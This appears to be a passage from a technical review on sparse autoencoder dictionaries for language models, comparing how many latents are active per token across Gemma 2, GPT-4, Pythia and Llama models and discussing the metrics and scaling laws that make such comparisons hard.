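| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 50% | 262,144 | 11, 21, 36, 67, 121, 243 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 50% | 131,072 | 11, 19, 34, 53, 62, 114, 221, 276 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 | 50% | 131,072 | 20, 31, 48, 82, 150, 290 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34 | 76% | 131,072 | 21, 38, 72, 155, 333, 785 |

The L0 ranges at half depth overlap almost completely across model sizes. A researcher can download a 27B dictionary with an L0 of 31 or a 2B dictionary with an L0 of 121, so a statement such as "Gemma 2 27B uses 150 latents per token" describes a dictionary trained with one choice of the sparsity coefficient λ.

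If the two lists of six are paired in order from the strongest penalty to the weakest, the 27B dictionary has the higher L0 in every pair, by 82% in the first (20 versus 11) and 19% in the last (290 versus 243). This would be modest evidence that the larger model has more components above a given share of its activation, but only if each pair had the same λ.

But the folder names do not include λ, and there is reason to doubt that the values match. The 2B dictionaries belong to a separate series that Lieberum and colleagues made to study dictionary size. They kept λ the same across sizes in that series, but used a different range for their dictionaries of a million latents. They could also have used different values for the 27B dictionaries.

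The eight-entry 9B list probably mixes dictionaries from this series with others from the main collection. Google later added the λ values to the 9B files. In *Removing SAEs with LR != 7e-5*, a Hugging Face discussion of that update, Aric explains that it also removed some dictionaries with a different learning rate, which Google had not meant to release. The learning rate sets the size of each training step and can affect the finished dictionary, so the updated files are better for matching the models by λ.

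In the two 27B rows, the lowest L0 hardly changes from halfway to about three quarters of the way through the model, but the highest rises from 290 to 785. That rise is larger than any difference between models at half depth. If Google used the same values of λ at both layers, comparing model sizes at slightly different depths could easily produce a false trend. Even matching the depth exactly may not be enough, since a 46-layer model may not have reached the same stage of processing at its midpoint as a 26-layer model.

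The comparison also requires the error, which Lieberum and colleagues plotted as FVU and added loss against L0 for all three models at half depth, with the 27B model in separate plots. They did not tabulate the values or say whether the curves shift with model size.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries, has a complete set of figures for one smaller dictionary on its page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. The dictionary has 16,384 latents for layer 12 of the 2B model, an L0 of 80.5 and an FVU of 25%. It adds 0.11 to the model's normal loss of 2.94.

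The dictionary of the same size for the middle of the 9B model, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 20-gemmascope-res-16k*, has an L0 of 68, compared with 80.5 for the smaller model's dictionary. This difference does not by itself show that the larger model uses fewer latents. For each layer and size, Google designates the dictionary with an L0 closest to 100 as the default, so defaults can differ because the available L0s do. The difference would be meaningful only if the 9B dictionary also had an FVU of about 25% or an added loss of about 0.11, and even then it would compare only one point from each model's curve.

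### What should a comparison hold equal?

If researchers had the full curves for two models, they could compare L0 at the same λ, the same FVU or the same added loss, and the choice could change the answer.

Suppose a small model has 30 active features on every token. Ten strong features each account for 8% of the activation's squared length, and 20 weak ones account for 1% each. A larger model has 90 active features, with ten strong ones at 6% each and 80 weak ones at 0.5% each. In both models, the feature directions are all perpendicular, the mean activation is zero, and an ideal SAE has one latent for each feature.

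Suppose also that leaving out a strong feature adds 0.05 to the loss in either model, and that leaving out a weak one adds 0.005 in the small model and 0.001 in the larger one.

| Held equal | L0, small model | L0, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.007 | 30 | 10 |
| FVU of 20% | 10 | 50 |
| Added loss of at most 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Features actually active | 30 | 90 |

At the same λ, the larger model's dictionary has the lower L0. Each of the 80 weak features accounts for only 0.5% of the squared length, below the minimum of 0.7%, so the SAE drops them all. Their shares are this small because more features are active. With λ = 0.004, both dictionaries would keep every feature, and the L0s would be 30 and 90. Matching λ can therefore reverse the true order, and a result at a single λ would not reveal the reversal.

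At the same FVU, the larger model's dictionary has five times the L0 of the small model's, although the larger model has only three times as many active features. The ten strong features account for 80% of the variation in the small model's activations but only 60% in the larger model's, so the larger model's dictionary also needs 40 weak features to reach an FVU of 20%. FVU depends on how evenly the variation is spread over the features. If one direction made up 80% of the variation in the larger model, a single latent would give an FVU of 20%, however many weak features were also active.

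At the same added loss, the two L0s are equal, because the weak features hardly affect the next prediction. Equal added loss is the best criterion for counting the features a model uses to predict the next token, but a poor one for counting everything the model represents, since a feature may matter only for much later text, or not at all.

Added loss is also hard to compare between models of different sizes. The 27B model has 23 layers after the midpoint and the 2B has 13, so the same reconstruction error passes through more layers in the larger model, which could amplify or reduce it. A larger model also starts from a lower loss on the same text, and adding 0.1 may cancel much of its advantage over a smaller model. Two dictionaries with equal added loss therefore may not preserve the same share of what their models have learned.

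Results also depend on where researchers read the activations. Lieberum and colleagues found consistently higher added loss for the residual stream than for the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers, although FVU was roughly the same for all three. Their explanation is that all later layers depend on the residual stream, whereas one layer's output is usually a small part of it. Comparing residual-stream dictionaries in one model with feed-forward dictionaries in another would therefore mix the effect of location with the effect of model size.

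Training methods can also change added loss. McDougall and colleagues briefly trained some finished dictionaries further to reduce both the usual reconstruction error and the difference between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. They did this to favour latents that affect the model's output. Dictionaries trained this way may have lower added loss than ordinary ones at the same L0, so a comparison across model sizes should not mix the two kinds.

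The test text needs to match for similar reasons. Lieberum and colleagues measured added loss on several collections of documents and found the lowest values on mathematics problems and the highest on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. They suggest that the dictionaries did worse on other languages because they were trained mostly on English. If a larger model represents other languages in more detail than a smaller one, dictionaries trained mostly on English could miss much of the difference.

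A token's position in the text also affects the result. In the middle of the 9B model, the residual-stream error was close to zero at the start of a text, rose quickly over the first few tokens and then levelled off gradually. Lieberum and colleagues measured their main curves on texts of 1,024 tokens, and results on much shorter texts would probably be better.

The most convincing evidence would be that dictionaries for a larger model need a higher L0 at every FVU and every added loss, and that the gap remains when the dictionaries grow. The choice of criterion could not explain that gap. No such result has appeared for the Gemma models.

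### Do the active latents matter equally?

L0 gives the same weight to a latent that determines the next word and to one that barely affects it. If larger models had many more latents of the second kind, a higher L0 would exaggerate how much more they represent in any useful sense. Lieberum and colleagues checked for this by estimating how strongly each active latent influences the model's score for the correct next token. They converted the sizes of these influences into shares $p_i$ that sum to 1, and calculated

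$$\text{uniformity} = \frac{\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)}{\text{number of active latents}}$$

The numerator is the effective number of active latents. If four latents have equal influence, the effective number is 4 and the uniformity is 1. If one latent has 70% of the influence and the other three have 10% each, it is about 2.6 and the uniformity is 0.64.

In middle-layer dictionaries, influence became more spread out as more latents were active, most clearly in the residual stream. This relationship did not seem to depend on the size of the model or the dictionary. So at a given L0, the larger Gemma 2 models do not appear to have a larger share of active latents with little influence. This supports using L0 to compare the models, provided the right L0 for each is known. The influences are estimated from gradients, which predict the effect of a small change in a latent and can be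 wrong about the effect of removing it completely.

### Looser comparisons

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of model sizes but measured something different. They trained dictionaries on the token vectors in the output matrix, which converts the final activation into scores for the next token. They used Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-7B, an open model with a different architecture and training recipe. Each dictionary covered 32 checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training.

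The average density, or share of the dictionary used per vector, ranged from 1.17% to 2.26%. This is about a twofold difference, while the number of parameters varied more than fortyfold. However, neither density nor raw L0 is directly comparable between dictionaries of different sizes, so this result doesn't by itself rule out a strong effect of model size.

The errors also differ, with FVU ranging from 8% to 19%. He and colleagues used the same dictionary size and penalty weight for every model in another set of Pythia-style models, but those models all have 31 million parameters. They were studying when the output matrix develops during training.

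These counts also describe fixed vectors in the model's weights. The vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence, so it can't reflect the topic, language or speaker's tone of a particular text, all of which the residual stream at "bank" can carry. Even a perfectly matched comparison of output vectors would not show how many features are active while a model reads a text.

Dictionaries that span several layers are also difficult to compare across model sizes. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders for the 270M and 1B models. These predict the outputs of all the feed-forward layers from their inputs, and a single latent can contribute to more than one layer. For both models, McDougall and colleagues set a target of 50 or 150 active latents for the whole network. A target of 150 averages 8.3 per layer over the 18 layers of the 270M model and 5.8 over the 26 layers of the 1B model.

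A cross-layer dictionary could need a higher L0 for a deeper model simply because it has more layers to reproduce. Dividing L0 by the number of layers overcorrects if many latents serve several layers. A larger model's cross-layer L0 is therefore not comparable with a smaller model's single-layer L0, and comparing two cross-layer L0s requires knowing how many layers a typical latent spans.

### Why matched comparisons are rare

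The computing power and storage needed to train SAEs are part of the explanation. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs for more than 400 combinations of model, location and dictionary size, or more than 2,000 SAEs counting the different values of λ. This took over 20% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations. Even so, they trained dictionaries at only three layers of the 27B model, so the collection has the least data on its largest model, which is the one a comparison of sizes most needs.

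Storing the activations from 8 billion tokens at one location in the 9B model takes about 100 tebibytes. The 27B model is wider, so it needs about 130 tebibytes. Reading the data is also a bottleneck, since training a single SAE on the 9B at full speed requires reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk.

A comparison designed only to test the effect of model size would need much less compute than a complete collection of dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues needed 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens with a 131,072-latent dictionary on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours. Testing six values of λ at three depths in three models would require 54 dictionaries, or about 54 days on one such set of chips (less if several sets run in parallel), not counting the time to generate the activations. That is a lot of compute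 for a university group but little for a large AI company.

Research priorities probably matter as much as cost. Lieberum and colleagues ended their paper with a list of open problems they hoped others would tackle, including how latents relate across layers, how much SAEs miss, and how to extend a method for tracing computations to larger models. They did not ask how the number of active features changes with model size. The list in Gemma Scope 2 also omits that question, even though the collection covers five sizes of the same model family.

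McDougall and colleagues explain that their list reflects how their interests changed over the previous year, away from fundamental research on new SAE designs and towards tracing computations at scale and practical tasks, such as finding out why a model behaves strangely. Researchers can pursue those goals with any dictionary that gives useful latents for the model they are studying, without knowing whether the dictionary's L0 matches the number of features active in the model.

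## Can the number of active features be measured rather than set?

Researchers can estimate the right L0 from the dictionaries themselves, but the estimates are rough and cover only two small language models. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that an SAE recovers a model's features only if its L0 matches the number that are active, and that a mismatch can be detected from the latents. Its estimate is about 200 active latents per token for both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, well above the L0 of most released dictionaries. Other methods let the number of active latents vary from token to token, or choose the number that gives the shortest description of the activations, but they still depend on a budget or an error level that the researcher picks.

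### Too few latents, or too many

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first used artificial activations, for which they knew the true features. They created five features with perpendicular directions, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. The fifth feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. They then started another SAE from this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for the first four features each came to include a small amount of the fifth. When they made the fifth feature tend to be absent when the others were present, the latents included a negative amount of it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might acquire a negative component of the Harry Potter feature because the two rarely occur together.

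The SAE moves away from the correct solution because mixing lowers its reconstruction error. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with feature 2 on another 40%, both with strength 1. Suppose also that the SAE can use only one latent per input. The table gives the squared error for three dictionaries.

| Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Error, feature 1 alone | Error, both features | Average error |
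|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 of feature 1, 0.4 of feature 2 | Feature 2 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Feature 1 | Equal parts of both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows come from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, which holds latent 2 fixed. If latent 2 can also change, the error can fall to zero, but then no latent represents feature 2 by itself.

They also prove that this pressure exists for any number of perpendicular features. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE can use, tilting a latent slightly towards an omitted feature reduces the error on those inputs in proportion to the tilt. The added error on other inputs grows only with the square of the tilt, so a small enough tilt always reduces the overall error.

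In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, only the SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others were mixtures, probably because an SAE with more active latents than it needs can reconstruct the same activation in several ways.

Starting with too few active features also caused more lasting errors than starting with too many. An SAE that began at 20 and came down to 11 during training learned the correct features, while one that began at 2 and rose to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end.

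These results complicate the comparison of error curves in the previous section. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features, also limited to five latents, had an error of 4.88. When L0 is below the true number of active features, a low error can therefore be a sign that the latents mix features. If features are more strongly correlated in one model than in another, the first model's dictionary can mix them more effectively and may appear to need fewer latents.

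### How overlap between latents reveals the right L0

Latents that have absorbed the same feature point in more similar directions. If two otherwise perpendicular latents of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature, their cosine similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measure the average overlap over all pairs of latents,

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(w_i, w_j)\right|$$

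where $w_i$ is the dictionary direction of latent $i$. They train dictionaries at many L0s and look for the one with the least overlap. In the 50-feature test, this was the true value of 11. It was still roughly 11 when they squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, so that the features themselves overlapped a little.

JumpReLU SAEs gave a second sign of the right L0. Their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights, even though a heavier penalty should normally lower it steadily.

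The language model experiments mostly used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest latent values across a batch of tokens. The researcher sets the average number of active latents per token, but individual tokens can have more or fewer. The first experiments covered layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, using SAEs with 32,768 latents each.

As an independent check, they ran more than 100 probing tasks, in which a simple classifier tries to recognise a labelled property of a text from a few latents. This should be harder if the latents mix features.

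| Model | Layer | SAE type | Where overlap is lowest | Suggested L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | BatchTopK | Within a long, shallow stretch | About 200 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7 | BatchTopK | At a clear minimum | About 200 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | BatchTopK | About 200 | 200–250 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | JumpReLU | About 250–300 | 200–250 |

Probing worked best near the suggested values, just above the point where overlap starts to rise sharply as L0 falls. Overlap is not always lowest there. At high L0s, overlap and probing results agreed less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend the overlap metric mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low, alongside probing where labelled data exist.

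A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12, some latents seemed to have become purer and others more mixed.

Minimum overlap may also not identify the true features of a language model. In the toy models, the true directions were perpendicular or nearly so. If related features have similar directions in a language model, the latents of a correct dictionary would overlap too, and the metric could favour a less accurate dictionary. The probing tasks do not settle this, because they test properties that people chose to label, which may be a small part of what the model represents.

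An L0 of 200 is also high compared with the limit for random feature directions. According to the formula from Li and colleagues, at the width of Gemma 2 2B, a threshold can identify the active features without error only if at most about 36 out of a million are active. The model may work despite some errors, its features may be arranged better than at random, or several of the 200 latents may represent parts of the same feature.

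### Two models are too few for a comparison by size

Model size may still have an effect, even though the estimates for both models are about 200. Llama 3.2 1B has roughly half as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B, and the two models also differ in design and training data. The estimates are also imprecise. In the earlier $10/i$ example, a hundredfold increase in the total number of features raised the number of active features by less than 60%. The results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B range from 200 to 300, so this method could barely detect an increase of that size, let alone the effect of doubling the parameters.

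The result also depends on dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, overlap was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, which is the average number active among the 25 most common features. The metric therefore estimates how many of the active features the dictionary has latents for. With 32,768 latents, it could give the same L0 for a small and a large model that differ only in their rarer features.

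A useful comparison would repeat the whole procedure on several models from one family, with dictionaries of increasing size, and check whether the suggested L0 levels off. Each point on each curve requires training another SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to avoid training so many SAEs by adjusting the L0 automatically during training, which worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

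### Letting the number vary with the input

Several designs let the number of active latents vary by input. The variation shows which inputs need more latents than others, but not necessarily how many a typical input needs.

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues' *SoftSAE* (2026) adds a small network that predicts from each activation how many latents to use, with a penalty when the average prediction exceeds a budget. They tested only one language model, Gemma 2 2B, at layer 12, with budgets of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. A budget of 20 gave an L0 of 18. The researcher therefore still sets the average, so the same budget would give a similar L0 on Gemma 2 9B.

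Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, covered a much wider range of model sizes, from Pythia-70m to two models with 14 billion parameters. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of 250,000 texts from 0 to 10, on criteria such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. They then trained a linear probe to predict each rating from the model's activation at the last token. A fixed S-shaped curve converts the prediction into a number of latents between 20 and 320. A text with a predicted complexity of 3.2 received 95 latents, and one with 8.9 received 294.

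The probe predicted the ratings more accurately for larger models, so the number of latents followed the ratings more closely. This difference concerns how easily a probe can read complexity from an activation. Yao and colleagues used the same range of 20 to 320 latents and the same dictionary size of 16,384 for all eight models in their main experiments. If the probe predicted the ratings perfectly, the 70-million-parameter model and the 14-billion-parameter ones would receive the same number of latents for any given text.

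An adaptive SAE's counts can also reflect its own limitations. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a design in which the distribution of latents per token had two peaks. The lower peak came from the marker at the start of every text, which has the same activation each time. One latent could reproduce that activation, but the SAE used about ten.

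Another approach adds latents until their combined length is close to that of the activation. It needs no target L0, but it assumes that the features are as close to perpendicular as possible. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that it adds a loss setting that may affect the result, and that it tends to give much higher L0s than researchers usually consider practical.

### Choosing the shortest description

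Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending an activation to someone who already has the dictionary. The sender has to specify which latents are active and how strong each one is. With $B$ bits for each strength, the message needs at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 n)$$

bits. A larger dictionary can reduce the L0, but it takes more bits to identify each latent. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the best one gives the shortest message.

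For example, a published SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. With 7 bits per strength, it needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, although this description is exact and the SAE explains only 93% of the variance. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1 and need about 2,006 bits by the formula. (Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, the result of multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) With either figure, the ordinary SAE gives the shortest description.

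This criterion penalises some kinds of feature splitting that L0 rewards. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. With one latent for each feature, the L0 is 0.2. Adding a third latent for tokens with both features, and reserving the other two for tokens with only one feature, reduces the L0 to 0.19. But it increases the shortest description of which latents are active from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per token. If the features instead occur together on 9% of tokens, the third latent is worthwhile because it reduces the description to 0.60 bits.

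Researchers could therefore use description length to choose L0 and dictionary size together, but they would still have to choose the error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that description length can't be used to choose an L0 for a given dictionary size, because changing the L0 also changes the error. A comparison between models would also face the problem described in the previous section, where holding FVU equal and holding added loss equal gave different answers. Ayonrinde and colleagues have no results for language models of different sizes, because they tested their method only on images of handwritten digits, where it selected latents resembling pen strokes.

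*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies the same criterion to DINOv3, a vision model. Dictionaries with latents grouped into blocks described its activations in fewer bits than ordinary SAEs, and blocks of two to four dimensions were the most efficient. A feature with several dimensions can activate more than one latent, so if a larger language model had more such features, its L0 could be higher without the model representing more properties.

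### Features may be hidden in the error

Any count of latents leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that much of this error can be predicted from the activation. Features with no latent of their own could produce predictable error, whereas random noise added to the activation would not. Some of the error appears to be non-linear, though, so it may not all consist of missing features.

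The error is large enough that it could contain many weak features. In Stępień and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, raising the L0 of a BatchTopK SAE from 19 to 38 increased the explained variance only from 83.1% to 85.7%, so each additional latent accounted for about 0.14% of the variance on average. If the remaining 14.3% came entirely from features of that size, about 100 more would be active on each token. If the features were weaker, the number would be higher.

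This could bias a comparison between models even if their dictionaries have the same L0 and the same FVU. Suppose both dictionaries have an L0 of 50 and leave 20% of the variance unexplained. If each missing feature accounts for 0.5% of the variance in the small model and 0.1% in the large one, the small model's dictionary misses 40 features and the large model's misses 200, so the true totals are 90 and 250. Larger dictionaries would reveal some of the missing features, but not those too weak for the SAE to use.

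### Plausible latents from untrained models

An SAE can also find apparently meaningful latents in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues studied Pythia models with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Automated interpretability metrics typically have a language model describe when a latent is active, then test whether the description predicts the latent's activity on other text. They found that these scores did not distinguish trained models from random ones.

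This can happen partly because a random transformer still carries information about its input. Different tokens start with different vectors, and random layers do not erase all the differences. A latent that is active only on the word "bank" is easy to describe, even if the model has learned nothing about banks.

Counting only the latents with good interpretability scores would therefore not ensure that a comparison counts learned features. A larger model has a wider residual stream and more layers even before training, and either could change the L0 needed for a given error. To isolate the effect of training, researchers could fit matching dictionaries to trained and random versions of each model size. If the required L0 rose equally with model size in both versions, the increase would not be evidence that larger models learn to represent more features per token. The estimates of about 200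 lack this control because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used only trained language models.

### The active set changes with small edits

Adding an adjective before a noun can switch off many of the latents active on the noun, which should not happen if active latents are a simple list of properties. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the latents active on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", using 200 nouns and up to five adjectives for each. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the original latents switched off. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth, approaching about 50% in deep layers after a single adjective.

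Fixed sparsity can't explain the whole effect. In a TopK SAE, a new latent has to displace an old one, but Bolik and colleagues also found losses in the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, where the number of active latents can vary. Feature absorption is another possible cause, but those dictionaries use a training method meant to reduce it. When the researchers added random latent directions to an activation, interference switched off some existing latents, but these losses did not follow the same pattern across layers as the original ones.

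Many of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network, a share that peaked at about 50% to 80% in the middle layers for most of the Gemma dictionaries. The model may have used the information in these latents before the layer the researchers examined, so a count at one layer can miss features that matter elsewhere in the computation.

Bolik and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models from 270M to 27B and found broadly similar patterns, with no clear numerical trend by size. A related test compared groups of words that share active latents with human categories such as birds, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Using the 16,000-latent dictionaries with the highest L0 targets, the best layer scored:

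| Model | Agreement with human categories |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.456 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.461 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.439 |

Replacing half of the active latents does not change the L0 if an equal number of new ones switch on. Averaging over many tokens would then give a stable count for each model, even if the individual latents were unstable. Sensitivity to wording is a greater problem when comparing *which* features are active. Two models could appear to represent different properties of a shovel because one adjective changed the active set more in one model than in the other. Variation between dictionaries trained from different random starting points adds to this problem. Researchers can reduce the effect of wording by using the same varied texts for both models and checking whether a latent stays active when the wording changes but the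 property it seems to represent does not.

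## Do larger models need larger dictionaries?

Larger models need larger dictionaries if the number of active latents per token stays the same. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's design and found that SAEs for larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. This could be because larger models have more features in total, have more features active on each token, or have activations with more structure that no small set of features can capture. Later counts of latents in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models do not show which explanation is right. Researchers also disagree about whether dictionary size reflects anything in the model, because a larger dictionary can lower its error by splitting or combining features that a smaller one already has.

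### The experiment on the GPT-4 series

The models in the series share an architecture and training setup, so they differ mainly in size. In each model, Gao and colleagues read the residual stream five sixths of the way through the network. They expected a late layer to contain many features, but wanted to avoid the last layers, which specialise in predicting the next token. In early tests on GPT-2 small, dictionaries for the last layer were worse than those for layer 8.

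Before training, they subtracted the mean of each activation's entries and scaled the result to length 1, so that every token had the same weight in the error. Without this step, the first token of each text would dominate the error, because its activation is more than ten times as long as the others in most layers of GPT-2 small. The FVUs they report are for these rescaled activations. Lieberum and colleagues instead divided all the activations at a location by one constant, so the FVUs for GPT-4 and Gemma 2 are not quite comparable.

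To compare model sizes, Gao and colleagues gave every SAE 32 active latents per token and varied the dictionary size over a range that includes 10,000 to 100,000 latents. The scale for training compute spans a factor of a million, with GPT-4 at the top. When error is plotted against dictionary size, the curves for larger models are higher, so an SAE needs more latents to reach a given error on a larger model. The curves are also flatter, so doubling the dictionary removes a smaller share of the error. Gao and colleagues describe the exponent of these curves as worse for larger models, but do not give its value for each model.

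A flatter curve sharply increases the number of latents needed to reduce the error. If the part of the error that a larger dictionary can remove is proportional to $n^{-b}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, halving that part takes $2^{1/b}$ times as many latents. For GPT-2 small, $b$ is about 0.26, which gives a factor of 14. The formula fitted to GPT-4 implies a $b$ of 0.16 with 32 active latents, which gives a factor of about 70. This comparison is rough because GPT-2 small has a different design and its activations were taken at a different relative depth.

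The experiment may understate the effect of model size, because its texts were only 64 tokens long. Activations were harder to reconstruct later in a text, and Gao and colleagues suggest that the residual stream contains more features there. They also acknowledge that 64 tokens may be too few to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. If larger models keep track of more than smaller ones over long texts, an experiment on short texts would miss some of the difference.

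Training problems could instead make the necessary dictionary look larger than it is. Some latents stop activating during training, and these "dead" latents contribute nothing. Up to 90% of latents died in some tests without countermeasures, but only 7% died in GPT-4's 16-million-latent dictionary, which was trained with them. Larger dictionaries also need more training tokens. For GPT-4, the number needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so a dictionary 16 times larger needs about six times as many tokens. The team lacked the compute to keep training the 16-million-latent dictionary until its error stopped falling.

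### Trading latents in the dictionary for active latents

For GPT-4 itself, Gao and colleagues varied both the dictionary size $n$ and the number of active latents $k$, and fitted one formula to the error:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \,\ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

The two constants are $\alpha = -0.50$ and $\zeta = -1.32$. The number of active latents has the coefficients $\beta_k = 0.26$ and $\eta = -0.085$, dictionary size has $\beta_n = -0.017$, and their interaction has $\gamma = -0.042$. For about a million latents ($n = 2^{20}$) and $k = 32$, the first exponent is −1.85 and the second is −1.61. The two terms are therefore 0.157 and 0.199, which add up to a predicted error of 0.356.

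Only the first term depends on the dictionary size $n$. For a fixed number of active latents $k$, it is proportional to $n^{\beta_n + \gamma \ln k}$, where the exponent is −0.163 for 32 active latents and −0.221 for 128. Enlarging the dictionary therefore helps more when more latents can be active.

| Dictionary size | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.419 | 0.374 | 0.336 |
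| 1,048,576 | 0.356 | 0.313 | 0.277 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.299 | 0.261 | 0.231 |

The formula applies only when $k$ is small compared with the model's width. The plot of the fit ends below a million latents, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

At a million latents, doubling $k$ from 32 to 64 reduces the error from 0.356 to 0.313. Keeping $k$ at 32 and making the dictionary 16 times larger reduces it to 0.299. The dictionary would have to be about seven times larger to match the effect of doubling $k$, or about four times larger when starting from 131,072 latents.

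This substitution makes the comparison between model sizes ambiguous. Suppose SAEs with a million latents and a $k$ of 32 have an error of 0.313 on a small model and 0.356 on a larger one. If the larger model follows the GPT-4 formula, its SAE could match the small model's error either with a dictionary seven times larger and the same $k$, or with the same dictionary and a $k$ of 64. An experiment that keeps $k$ at 32 can reveal only the need for a larger dictionary.

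The two changes do differ in how much information the SAE uses. If the strength of each latent takes 7 bits, a dictionary of a million latents with a $k$ of 32 needs 864 bits per token by the description-length formula in the previous section. Making the dictionary 16 times larger raises this to 992 bits, while doubling $k$ raises it to 1,728. The larger dictionary therefore gives a more compact description than the larger $k$, and it also has the lower error, but this doesn't establish how many features GPT-4 has active.

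### Why would a larger model be harder to reconstruct?

If a larger model has more features in total, a dictionary of a given size will leave more of them out. In Michaud and colleagues' allocation model, a dictionary covers the most common features first, so the missing ones would be rare. Adding latents would gradually cover them.

If a larger model has more features active on each token, 32 latents will cover a smaller share of them. An SAE can partly compensate with latents that each represent a combination of features, but it may need a great many, since 1,000 features form 499,500 possible pairs. A larger model could therefore need a larger dictionary even if it had the same features as a smaller one.

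A larger model's activations may also contain more non-sparse structure. In the GPT-4 formula, the second term does not shrink as the dictionary grows. With 32 active latents, it is 0.199, more than half of the error at a million latents. Gao and colleagues had not expected this term, since a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything, but their fits were substantially worse without it. They suggest that activations contain a range of components, some with much less structure than others.

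When SAEs were trained on random vectors, which have no structure to learn, their error fell only as $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. The vectors had 768 dimensions, the same as GPT-2 small's activations, on which the error fell roughly as $n^{-0.26}$. At an exponent of −0.04, halving the error takes about 33 million times as many latents. If unstructured components make up more of a larger model's activations, its error curve would be higher and flatter even if it had no additional features.

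The random part of an activation is harder to reconstruct in a wider model, even with the same dictionary size. If an activation of width $d$ is completely random, the best-fitting of $n$ random dictionary directions captures at most about $2 \ln n / d$ of its squared length. With 131,072 directions, this is 3.1% at a width of 768 and 0.3% at ten times that width. An SAE with 32 active latents would therefore leave more of the random part unexplained in the wider model.

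Fitting the formula separately to each model in the series would help distinguish these explanations, but Gao and colleagues give coefficients only for GPT-4. If larger models only have more features in total, the gap between the models' curves should close as the dictionaries grow, even with $k$ at 32. If larger models have the same features but activate more of them at once, raising $k$ for those models should close the gap. A gap due to unstructured components should remain until $k$ is a sizeable fraction of the width.

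The public Gemma Scope dictionaries could support a smaller version of this test, because they include several sizes at the middle layer of both Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The 9B dictionaries with the same penalty weight all have an L0 of about 50, so any drop in error among them comes from having more latents. If the 2B model's error levelled off at a dictionary size where the 9B model's was still falling, the larger model would probably have more features left to find.

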